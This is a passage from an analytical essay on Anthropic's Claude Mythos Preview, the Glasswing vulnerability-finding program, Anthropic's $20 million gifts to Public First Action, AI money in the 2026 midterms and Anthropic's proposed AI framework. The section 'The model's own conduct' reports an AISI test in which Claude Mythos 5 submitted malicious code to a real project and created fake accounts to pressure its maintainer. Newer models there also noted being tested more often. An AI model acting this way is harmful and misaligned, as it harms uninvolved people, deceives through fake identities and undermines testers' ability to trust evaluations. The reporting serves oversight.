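The essay also describes an experiment by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software. Semgrep pointed Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models to the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep narrowed the search to the exact function. This experiment is closer to Anthropic's method than AISLE's test is, and it suggests that Mythos Preview had a real advantage in searching.

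Fort acknowledged he had not shown that small models could find and exploit the flaws on their own. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he argued that people were confusing these small experiments with AISLE's real product, which he said matches and sometimes beats Mythos at finding new flaws. Some support for this came in June, when the security firm VulnCheck described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it.

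Bruce Schneier went further than Fort, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June that the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true". The Firefox, XBOW and Semgrep results make his claim hard to accept in general, though he was right that Anthropic had withheld most of the details that would settle the question. The essay on overstatement adds that Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE, so he may not be a fully independent judge of its research.

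If AISLE is even partly right, Anthropic's model would be less special than its announcement suggested. But attackers would also already have had access to much of the same ability, and withholding one model could not take it away from them.

### The evidence available on 21 July

By the time Anthropic announced the second donation, published tests and reviews supported what it wrote about Mythos Preview's discoveries. Its warning that such models could threaten hospitals and the energy grid was less certain. Hospitals and utilities often run old software and are slow to update it, so they resemble the weakly defended networks in AISI's simulations more than large technology companies do. But an attacker would still need access to a comparable model, a way into the network, and enough time undetected to do damage, and nobody had tested all of that together.

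Repairs were also going slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high-severity or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some delay was normal, since many of the reports were recent and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is made public. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to slow down. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could recover.

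Anthropic expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use the same models to fix software before anyone attacks it. During the transition, though, people can easily find vulnerabilities faster than they can fix them, which is probably the strongest reason to think the threat was serious in the short term.

### What happened afterward

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%.

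If attackers exploited 1.4% of vulnerabilities in both years, the number exploited roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400, because the total was much larger. A steady percentage also suggests that attackers were not exploiting most of the new discoveries. The count is only a rough guide to harm, since attackers may use one flaw against a single victim and another against thousands. It also includes flaws that people found with any AI model, or without one.

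By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 vulnerabilities whose public records credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 it had counted that year (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Patrick Garrity, the researcher who did the count, thought this undermined the claim that Mythos was dangerous.

Two exploited flaws out of 442 is a low rate, but Anthropic would hope for a low rate, since it found the flaws before attackers did and reported them privately so that maintainers could fix them. The rate doesn't measure what criminals could have done with Mythos Preview, because they did not have it. The count also leaves out most of what Glasswing partners did. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that when a company like Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own software, the flaw doesn't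 appear in Anthropic's public records.

#### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Garrity's other main criticism was that few of Anthropic's findings led to fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Garrity counted 217 fixes, under 1% of the nearly 38,000 findings Anthropic had announced. Anthropic (2026) reported 629. Both numbers come from Anthropic's records for open-source software, which cover all its Claude models, not only Mythos.

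| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without review | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

Cornelißen attributed the difference to how the two totals are counted. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic. Garrity used the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", which is smaller. Garrity's firm sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service, so both have some commercial interest in the subject.

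Seven months after the launch, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the 5,087 findings they had received. This is a more sensible measure than the share of all 38,000 candidates repaired, since nobody had checked most of the candidates. The rate is better than Garrity's figure suggests but still low.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) blamed the shortage of people to check the findings. In October the company began offering free scans to projects that asked for them. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once, leaving much of the checking to them.

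A low repair rate is a fair criticism of Glasswing as a defensive program, but it is weak evidence that the threat was small. If the flaws are real and remain unrepaired, the software's users are more exposed, especially once attackers have models that can find the same flaws.

#### How serious the flaws were

Later evidence suggests that Claude overrated the severity of its findings. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings for flaws that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severely. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude far more often in April, but maintainers usually know better than contractors which parts of their code an attacker can reach.

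The 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic claims were real include duplicates of flaws that someone had already reported, and genuine flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix because they hardly matter in practice. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November. These duplicates made Anthropic's work less useful than the headline total implied. They also showed that other people were independently finding many of the same flaws, and there is no reason to think that only defenders can do so.

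Stenberg had a similar experience with a later batch of 45 reports from Anthropic. He wrote that 41 identified real problems, but mostly trivial ones that no user had run into. Of the 34 that his team had assessed or published by early November, it found that 19 were not security vulnerabilities and confirmed six that were, all of low severity. The other nine were still pending.

Curl still contained more serious flaws after its nearly clean scan in May. In October the project released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) had brought the release forward because he rated one of them high severity, a rating curl had given to only two others since 2021. He did not name the finder in his announcement, so neither side can use the flaw as evidence about Mythos.

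#### The model's own conduct

In October AISI published evidence of a different danger. During a July test of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no harm resulted. The testers had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given it internet access, so the test conditions differed from ordinary customer use.

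When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The model often recognized, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's assessment called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the drop in attacks harder to interpret.

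Anthropic's July warning was about such models falling "in the wrong hands", but in this case the model attacked someone outside the test while a government safety institute was using it. The report came out almost three months after the donation, so it cannot have been part of the public case for the donation, but it makes the threat look somewhat worse than the July statement did.

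## Whether Mythos explains why Anthropic gave again in July

Anthropic could have had a good reason to give another $20 million but given for a different reason. Suppose a town council buys a second fire engine and mentions a recent warehouse fire when it announces the purchase. The fire may be an excellent reason to own another engine, even if the council had budgeted for it the year before. Residents can judge the reason by looking at the fire and the town's equipment. To learn whether it moved the council, they would need to know what the councillors said and wrote before the vote.

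Mythos Preview gave Anthropic decent reason to worry about attacks on software. Outsiders can judge that reason from the published tests, but they know much less about how the company decided to donate. The public record of that decision is mostly announcements, dates and sums of money, which can rule out some explanations but are consistent with several others.

### Evidence that Mythos was a cause

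Anthropic asked for a power to block dangerous models only after it had announced Mythos. In his June essay, Dario Amodei connects Mythos, that request and a promise of money.

The essay is probably the best public evidence that Mythos contributed to the decision to give, because Amodei wrote it about six weeks before the donation rather than to explain it afterward. It also helps explain the fifteen-week gap between the Mythos announcement and the donation. Anthropic needed time to work out what it wanted from governments, and it would have been odd to fund a campaign for proposals it had not yet written.

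Mythos also appears on Anthropic's general policy page, so the company didn't choose the example only for one press release. This is weak evidence of motive, because a company would repeat a persuasive example whether or not the example had influenced its decisions.

Anthropic has also had a new example each time it has asked for something: the hiring test in February, Mythos in June and July, and the swarm of AI agents in September. Each event may have pushed the company further, or Amodei may have been growing steadily more worried about the pace of progress and cited the most vivid recent case. In the second case, Anthropic would have made much the same request without Mythos, though maybe later or less confidently. The July text fits this explanation slightly better, since it presents Mythos as an example of how quickly models are improving.

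The date of the February gift doesn't quite rule out Mythos as a cause, because a developer learns about its own models before it announces them. But nothing in the February statement suggests that Anthropic had Mythos in mind.

### Anthropic's position in mid-2026

Anthropic was expanding in Washington well before April. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, compared with $360,000 in the same period of 2025. That quarter ended a week before the company announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic registered its employee-funded political action committee, AnthroPAC, four days before the announcement.

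Anthropic's lobbying spending rose another 26% in the second quarter, to $1.97 million, more than the chipmaker Nvidia spent, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) noted that the company spent over $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Spending kept growing after the donation, at least across the industry. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second.

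Some of the lobbying concerned Anthropic's own problems. Anthropic had spent the early part of the year fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified settings, while Trump administration officials called the company "woke". Its first-quarter lobbying disclosures listed defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". By the second quarter it was concentrating on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. Its lobbyists were meeting officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, whose June order gave them more to discuss.

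Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) put the company's value at $965 billion.

Alex Bores then lost his primary on 23 June, a setback for the cause Anthropic was funding. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result a disappointment for Public First Action's network. It was less of a defeat for the policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described the result as unlikely to frighten other candidates away from supporting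 AI safety.

A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against industry spending on races like this one. Axios reported that none of the money came from Anthropic.

### What each explanation predicts

The second gift has at least five plausible explanations. If they imply differences in its timing, size, recipient or conditions, its details can help distinguish them.

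| Explanation | Timing | Amount | Recipient | Ban on election use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos increased Anthropic's concern | After April, probably once it had written its proposals | No particular sum | A group seeking stronger rules, or one that repairs software | No prediction |
| Anthropic already meant to keep funding the group | Any time in 2026 | Similar to February | Public First Action | Same as February |
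| Anthropic was reacting to Bores's defeat and the coming midterms | Soon after 23 June | Enough to matter against Leading the Future | A group with a role in elections | None, unless the law required one |
| Anthropic wanted help in its disputes with the government | During or soon after a dispute | No particular sum | Potential allies in Congress, or people close to the administration | No prediction |
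| Anthropic was preparing to sell shares | Between June and the sale | Small next to the company's finances | A group unlikely to upset officials or investors | Strict, to limit controversy |

#### Amount

Twenty million dollars is a large sum in politics, more than five times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year, but it is small for the company. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) gives first-half revenue as $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, so the gift equaled a little over five hours of sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts cash flow for the same six months at a positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic could have made the donation with a fairly weak motive, so the size of the gift is poor evidence of how alarmed the company was.

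The fact that Anthropic gave exactly the same amount in July as in February is more informative. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% above the previous quarter. Combined with the first-half total, this implies revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Relative to Anthropic's revenue, the July gift was less than half as large as the February one. If the amount had depended on either how alarmed Anthropic was or how much it could afford, it should have grown. The identical sum looks more like a continued commitment than a reaction to a shock, although Anthropic may have just preferred a round number or considered $20 million the right size for a serious gift.

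#### Recipient and conditions

Anthropic chose Public First Action in February. Mythos could have strengthened Anthropic's reasons for staying with the group, but it is unlikely to explain the original choice or the ban on election use, which covered both gifts.

Federal law offers a simple explanation for that ban, since it prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer reported that Anthropic disclosed the restriction on its first gift only after being asked whether the gift complied. That doesn't prove that the law was Anthropic's reason, but a contractor would need to be careful whatever its motive for giving, so the restriction is weak evidence of that motive.

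The disputes with the government don't explain Anthropic's choice of recipient well. Public First Action campaigns for rules on advanced AI, while the Pentagon dispute was about military contracts and conditions of use, which Anthropic's lobbyists were already raising directly. A company trying to placate the White House would hardly fund the main opponent of a group whose views are close to the administration's. Anthropic might have wanted allies in Congress who could protect it from the administration, which would explain the choice, but there is no direct evidence for this.

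#### Timing

The gift came exactly fifteen weeks after the Mythos announcement and fifteen weeks before the election, so its timing alone doesn't support one explanation over the other. Amodei's promise of financial backing is more useful evidence because he made it around 10 June, before the Commerce Department's order and before Bores lost. Neither event can have given Anthropic the idea of funding its proposals, though either could have affected when it paid, how much, or whether the money went to Public First Action.

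Anthropic had reportedly not donated again by 30 June, but it could have decided to do so before then. It may have decided in May and paid in July, or decided in the week of the announcement.

Bores's defeat could well have made a public show of support more attractive. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that political committees spend money partly to send "a signal to other politicians". According to him, Public First Action wants lawmakers to know that they can count on its support if they lead on AI regulation. Another $20 million from a famous company would have reassured those lawmakers four weeks after the group's best-known candidate lost.

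But Transformer thought the group looked like a more credible rival to Leading the Future while people still believed Anthropic was funding its super PACs. A company trying to restore that impression would not have opened its announcement by ruling out election use. The personal donations fit an electoral motive much better. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC to support congressional candidates who favor stronger government oversight of AI. Their reasons for giving are not necessarily Anthropic's, but at least some people at the company wanted to affect elections and had a more direct way to do so.

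#### The share offering

Stan linked the growth in lobbying to the planned share sales, reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a friendly reception in Washington. That is a reasonable explanation for the lobbying but a weaker one for the donation, which risked making the reception worse.

When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, it warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, it also said that it had backed political groups and expected to continue. A prospectus is supposed to list even unlikely risks, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected serious harm. Still, the company knew that its advocacy could hurt it and expected to continue anyway.

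Anthropic probably didn't hurry to give the money before outside shareholders could object. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, so ordinary investors could not easily have blocked a later gift. The offering may still have encouraged the donation indirectly, since a reputation for responsibility is useful to a company selling shares, but Anthropic had been cultivating that reputation for years before July.

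#### Self-interest in general

A broader explanation is that companies pay to influence the rules they will have to follow. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) takes this view of the whole industry. The center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on money in politics, counts Anthropic among a small group of donors with "a clear interest" in how governments regulate AI. It says these donors have given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups.

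Anthropic certainly has such an interest. But it had the same interest in February and would have had it in May or August, so the interest doesn't explain why the company gave again in July. An interest in the rules also doesn't predict which side a company will fund. OpenAI's president has a large stake in AI too, and he gave to Leading the Future. Self-interest explains a gift to Public First Action only if strict rules would help Anthropic more than they would hurt it, which is the regulatory-capture charge. Critics could be right about that, but the date and size of the second gift are not additional evidence for it.

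### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once, partly because they address different questions. For example, Anthropic may have wanted from the start to keep supporting Public First Action. Mythos may then have led Amodei to conclude that transparency was not enough, which changed what the company wanted the group's campaign to achieve. The approaching election and Bores's defeat may have made July seem a good time, and campaign finance law may have determined the conditions. The public record is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm all of it.

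Mythos explains the new demands better than it explains the new money. The recipient, amount and restriction match those of a gift Anthropic made before it announced the model, while the demand for a power to block models came afterwards. A second donation in 2026 seems fairly likely even without Mythos, given how quickly Anthropic's income and political activity were growing. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have asked for binding rules by then.

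Internal records could settle much of this. The board's papers are an obvious place to look, although $20 million is small enough for Anthropic that its directors may not have discussed the gift at length. A budget request from the policy team might be more revealing. Different documents would point in different directions:

- A plan from February for more than one payment would suggest that the second gift was coming anyway.
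- A funding proposal from April or May that relied on Mythos would strongly support the company's stated reason.
- Messages from late June asking for money because Bores had lost would point to the election, or at least explain the date.
- If Mythos appeared only in drafts of the announcement, after Anthropic had fixed the amount and the date, the company had probably chosen it to present a decision it had already made.

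A commercial argument in those papers would not show that the safety argument was insincere. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its staff could properly have written that a donation would both reduce the danger from models like Mythos and be good for the business.

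Testimony from Brad Carson of Public First Action would also help. He commented on drafts of Amodei's June essay, so he may know whether he and Amodei were already discussing a second gift, and what reason Amodei gave. Documents from before 21 July would be better evidence than later recollections, because everyone involved has now read the announcement.

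## Whether the $40 million was policy funding or election spending

Anthropic says that its gifts to Public First Action "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", but many news reports have treated the company as a participant in the midterms. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described the committee that was advertising for Alex Bores as backed by Anthropic. In June, the headline of Rogelberg's report described Anthropic and OpenAI as fighting a $27 million "proxy war" over the seat Bores wanted. Both descriptions of Anthropic's role could be partly right, because a gift that is kept entirely out of campaigns can still free up other money for the recipient to spend on them.

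### How the restriction became public

The February announcement did not rule out spending on elections. Anthropic complained that there were few organized efforts to "help mobilize people and politicians" who understood what was at stake, which sounded a lot like campaigning. The same day, Bloomberg Government reported that the recipient, Public First Action, was supporting congressional candidates who favored AI safety rules. The group also announced advertisements for Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee. Readers of that day's news would probably have assumed that Anthropic was helping to pay for campaign ads.

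When Transformer revealed the restriction in April, Anthropic's description of it mentioned only federal elections. Blackburn was running for a state office, so that wording alone would have let Anthropic's money pay for ads supporting her, though there is no evidence that it did.

In early July a spokesman for the group gave CNBC a broader description, saying the money was for educating the public about AI policy and not for political purposes. Two weeks later Anthropic extended its own wording to state and local races. Their public statements don't show whether the original agreement already covered those races or the two sides tightened it after the first reports.

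Some later coverage mentioned the restriction, and some left it out. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, mentioned it right after describing the gifts. In October, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) left it out. It reported that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, and that Anthropic substantially funded the group. Both statements may be true, but together they suggest that Anthropic's money went to Wiener. "Gift" is also the wrong word, since neither the nonprofit nor its super PACs may give money to a candidate for Congress.

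### What the law and the restriction allow

Public First Action is allowed to do some election work itself, as long as that is not its main activity. Transformer explains that people usually take this to mean less than half of its spending. Anthropic's terms are stricter and don't allow any of Anthropic's money to be used for election work.

They do allow issue advertisements, which don't ask for votes. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court gave examples of words that openly ask for a vote, such as "elect", "support" and "defeat", and an ad without them usually avoids the strictest campaign finance rules. The IRS uses a broader test that considers circumstances such as whether an ad names a candidate, when it runs and whether it is aimed at voters in that candidate's race.

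One Public First Action campaign shows how hard it can be to separate policy advocacy from election spending. Its ads said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told voters to call and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. Transformer noted that the IRS doesn't necessarily count such an ad as political activity, because it doesn't directly tell people how to vote. But praising a congressman to his constituents in an election year may help him get reelected.

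Whether Anthropic's promise allows the Gottheimer campaign therefore depends on what Anthropic means by influencing an election, which the July announcement does not define. The campaign would be allowed if the promise only bars Anthropic's money from paying for ads that ask for votes, but probably not if it bars paying for anything likely to change votes.

A restricted gift works mainly through bookkeeping. The recipient agrees to the donor's terms, records the money separately, and charges only permitted costs to it, such as research, lobbying or issue ads. If Public First Action broke the terms, Anthropic could complain, sue or stop giving. Voters could do none of these things and cannot see the accounts. The group's annual tax return should show how much it spent on campaigns, but it will come out long after the election and won't match each expense to a donor.

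### Whether restricted money frees other money

Even perfect bookkeeping doesn't answer the main objection, which is that a gift for one purpose can pay for something the recipient was going to buy anyway. The recipient can then spend its other money elsewhere. Suppose a group has $20 million from donors who set no conditions, and plans to spend $15 million on policy work and $5 million on elections. A company then gives it $8 million for policy work only. The figures are invented, but the group has roughly these choices:

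| | Policy work | Elections | Elections as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | $15 million | $5 million | 25% |
| The gift replaces the group's own policy money | $15 million | $13 million | 46% |
| The gift adds to the group's policy work | $23 million | $5 million | 18% |

If the group uses the gift to replace its own policy money, it still obeys the restriction. It spends all $8 million from the company on policy and moves $8 million of its own from policy to elections, which more than doubles its election budget. Election spending must legally stay below half the group's budget, so by increasing the budget from $20 million to $28 million, the gift also raises that limit from $10 million to $14 million.

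The objection fails if the group uses the gift to do more policy work and leaves its election budget alone, if it had no policy spending to replace, or if its other donors had also barred election use. A gift can free up at most what the group would otherwise have spent on the permitted work. A donor can require the recipient to keep up its own policy spending, which would make the restriction about as strong as it sounds. Anthropic mentioned no such condition in either of its announcements.

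According to figures reported by Axios, Public First Action had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June. That was more than all the AI safety super PACs combined would report spending on campaigns by early November. The group could have paid for its election work without Anthropic's gifts if enough of its other donors allowed it. The company's literal claim is therefore quite plausible.

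The gifts also seem likely to have replaced some of the group's other money. Transformer quotes the group's stated mission as to "educate Americans on key AI issues", and the group would presumably have spent something on that without Anthropic. An outsider couldn't estimate how much election money the gifts freed without knowing what the group would have budgeted otherwise, and the group may never have written such a budget.

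Anthropic's support could also help the group beyond the money itself. Transformer argued that in the two months before the restriction became public, the belief that Anthropic was paying for campaigns probably helped attract other donors and reassured politicians that they could support regulation without losing an election. After April, that was harder to believe. Transformer concluded that the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". This turned out to be too pessimistic about the group's ability to raise money elsewhere.

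"Policy funding" describes what Anthropic gave better than "election spending", which refers to a possible side effect of unknown size. Reporters who use the second phrase should at least mention the restriction.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's leaders could influence elections much more directly by donating their own money, because the ban on contributions by government contractors applies to the company and not to its employees. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports that Dario Amodei gave to Public First PAC during the fight over Bores. Transformer's tracker of election filings lists gifts of $999,900 and $500,000 from members of Anthropic's technical staff.

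The staff money could pay for ads asking people to vote for a candidate. Since Public First PAC passed nearly all its second-quarter money to the committee supporting Bores, at least some of the staff money very probably helped his campaign. Journalists who call these super PACs "Anthropic-backed" are right that people at Anthropic support them, but the company's own, far larger $40 million was under different rules.

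### The Campaign Legal Center's criticism

In its September study of the AI industry, the Campaign Legal Center criticized both camps for similar behavior. It argued that a tiny group of companies, executives and investors is using its wealth to dominate the debate over its own regulation, crowding out ordinary people's concerns about jobs, safety and the environment. It compared the industry to oil and drug companies, and above all to cryptocurrency firms, which had recently spent heavily on elections and lobbying to resist strict oversight.

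The center described the $180 million from AI donors as "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies". That description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's gifts, which the company says cannot go to elections. If the $180 million includes all $40 million from Anthropic, those gifts make up more than a fifth of the total.

The broader criticism applies whether the $40 million was policy funding or election spending. A company that pays for issue ads and lobbying is still using money to shape the rules that govern it, and most citizens can't afford to do the same. Anthropic would say that its preferred rules would constrain it, but the center objects to unequal influence whichever side the money supports.

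The center wants more disclosure, better enforcement of the rules that keep outside spending independent of candidates, and eventually an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited corporate spending on elections, which it traces to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. More disclosure would help most with Public First Action, since it could show who paid for the group's election work. A cap on election spending would do more to restrain Leading the Future's super PACs, but it might well leave corporate grants for policy education legal.

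Campaign Legal Center has also accused the two networks of different kinds of secrecy, or at least has filed a formal complaint about only one of them. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint it filed with the FEC in May, alleging that Leading the Future's affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, routed payments through shell companies to conceal how they were spending their money.

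### What the networks spent

The two networks concentrated their spending on primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, of which $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing Bores in New York's 12th District. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Spending on the Bores race was fairly small at first. By mid-February, an industry-side super PAC had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Bloomberg Government reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was putting in $450,000 to help him. By the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million and Public First about $15 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Those figures total about $23 million, more than Sledge's count but less than the $27 million in Rogelberg's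 headline. The totals probably differ because some include allied groups.

Bores finished second, even though his side spent almost twice as much as the network opposing him. The industry's attack ads may have hurt him, or Micah Lasher may have been a stronger candidate. According to Rogelberg's headline, Lasher told both AI companies to "get lost".

Bloomberg reported that the Public First network spent over $63 million across the whole election. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a lower figure from FEC records. The network and other super PACs favoring AI safeguards had together reported $44.4 million in independent expenditures by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million for the industry side. At least about $19 million of Public First's spending must be missing from those records. They would not include issue ads, research or staff costs, so the missing portion is roughly where Anthropic's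 money should be if the restriction worked. Late filings and campaign costs that don't count as independent expenditures could also explain some of the difference.

Other groups were on the same side as Public First. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, was supported by tech workers and had raised $11.7 million. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, began giving because he feared industry money would scare candidates into silence.

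Leading the Future spent less than its opponents expected. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside the company. The network put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent, according to Stan. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

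### What the November results can show

Bloomberg reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won. That is a decent record, but party explains most of it. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Gage found that Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception.

Leading the Future had the same experience when it backed Republicans in three competitive races, for the Senate in South Carolina and for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and lost all three. But the industry's side beat the safety side in Florida's 25th District. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who defeated Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First.

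Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom one network or the other supported. One, Scott Wiener, ran against another Democrat, Connie Chan. For the other 12, guessing from party alone that every Democrat would win would have been right 11 times and wrong only about Ricketts. The list isn't a random sample, but AI money could explain little about these results that party doesn't.

Ricketts's win doesn't show how much Public First's support mattered either. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million opposing his challenger. Wiener's race might be a better test because party can't explain the result. According to Zhou, the $3 million for him could exceed all the money going to Chan's campaign, excluding outside spending. But he might have won without it, and outside groups often spend on the candidate who is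 already ahead.

That habit also makes win rates misleading. White describes a strategy of spending modest sums on many favored candidates who were going to win anyway, which rewards allies and makes the spender look powerful. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a likely or clear favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed in the primaries had won by early July, and only one had lost. This record means little without knowing how many were already well ahead.

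White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the sides supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. These losses don't show that the spending was useless, because a candidate who lost by three points might have lost by five without the ads, and a network may spend the most where its candidate is in the most trouble. To measure the effect, researchers would need similar races that differed mainly in how much AI money they attracted, and few existed in such a lopsided year.

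Voters also had their own reasons to care about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and that voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters said the same of other issues, including government corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

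Political money can also change what candidates say without changing who wins, and election results can't measure that. Lasher beat the candidate Public First had spent about $15 million supporting, but he too had campaigned on AI safety. He may have believed in it all along or seen that the subject was attracting money and attention.

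## Whether the proposed rules fit the threat

Politicians who campaigned on AI safety now have to decide what a safety law should contain, and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is one of the more detailed proposals they could start from. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to argue for binding rules, so one fair test of its proposal is what those rules would have done about Mythos Preview. The proposal can also be compared with what happened in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take two later models off the market although no such law was in place.

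### Mythos Preview under the framework

If the framework had been federal law by the start of 2026, it would have covered Anthropic, whose first-quarter revenue was roughly nine times the annual threshold. Training a model as capable as Mythos Preview almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic would have had to test the model for all four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations, and publish a summary of the results.

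It would not have had to do so quickly, though, because a limited release does not trigger a system card. Anthropic is a little inconsistent about this. Its introduction to the disclosure rules has developers publishing a card "whenever they release a covered model", but the detailed provision applies only to models deployed "for general access". Legislators would presumably copy the detailed provision.

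The six-monthly risk report would have covered Mythos Preview, but a company that published its last report in March could have waited until September, five months after the partners got the model. Anthropic published its hacking tests on the day of the announcement, which the framework would not have required. A less forthcoming developer could therefore have given a similar model to fifty companies and told the public much later.

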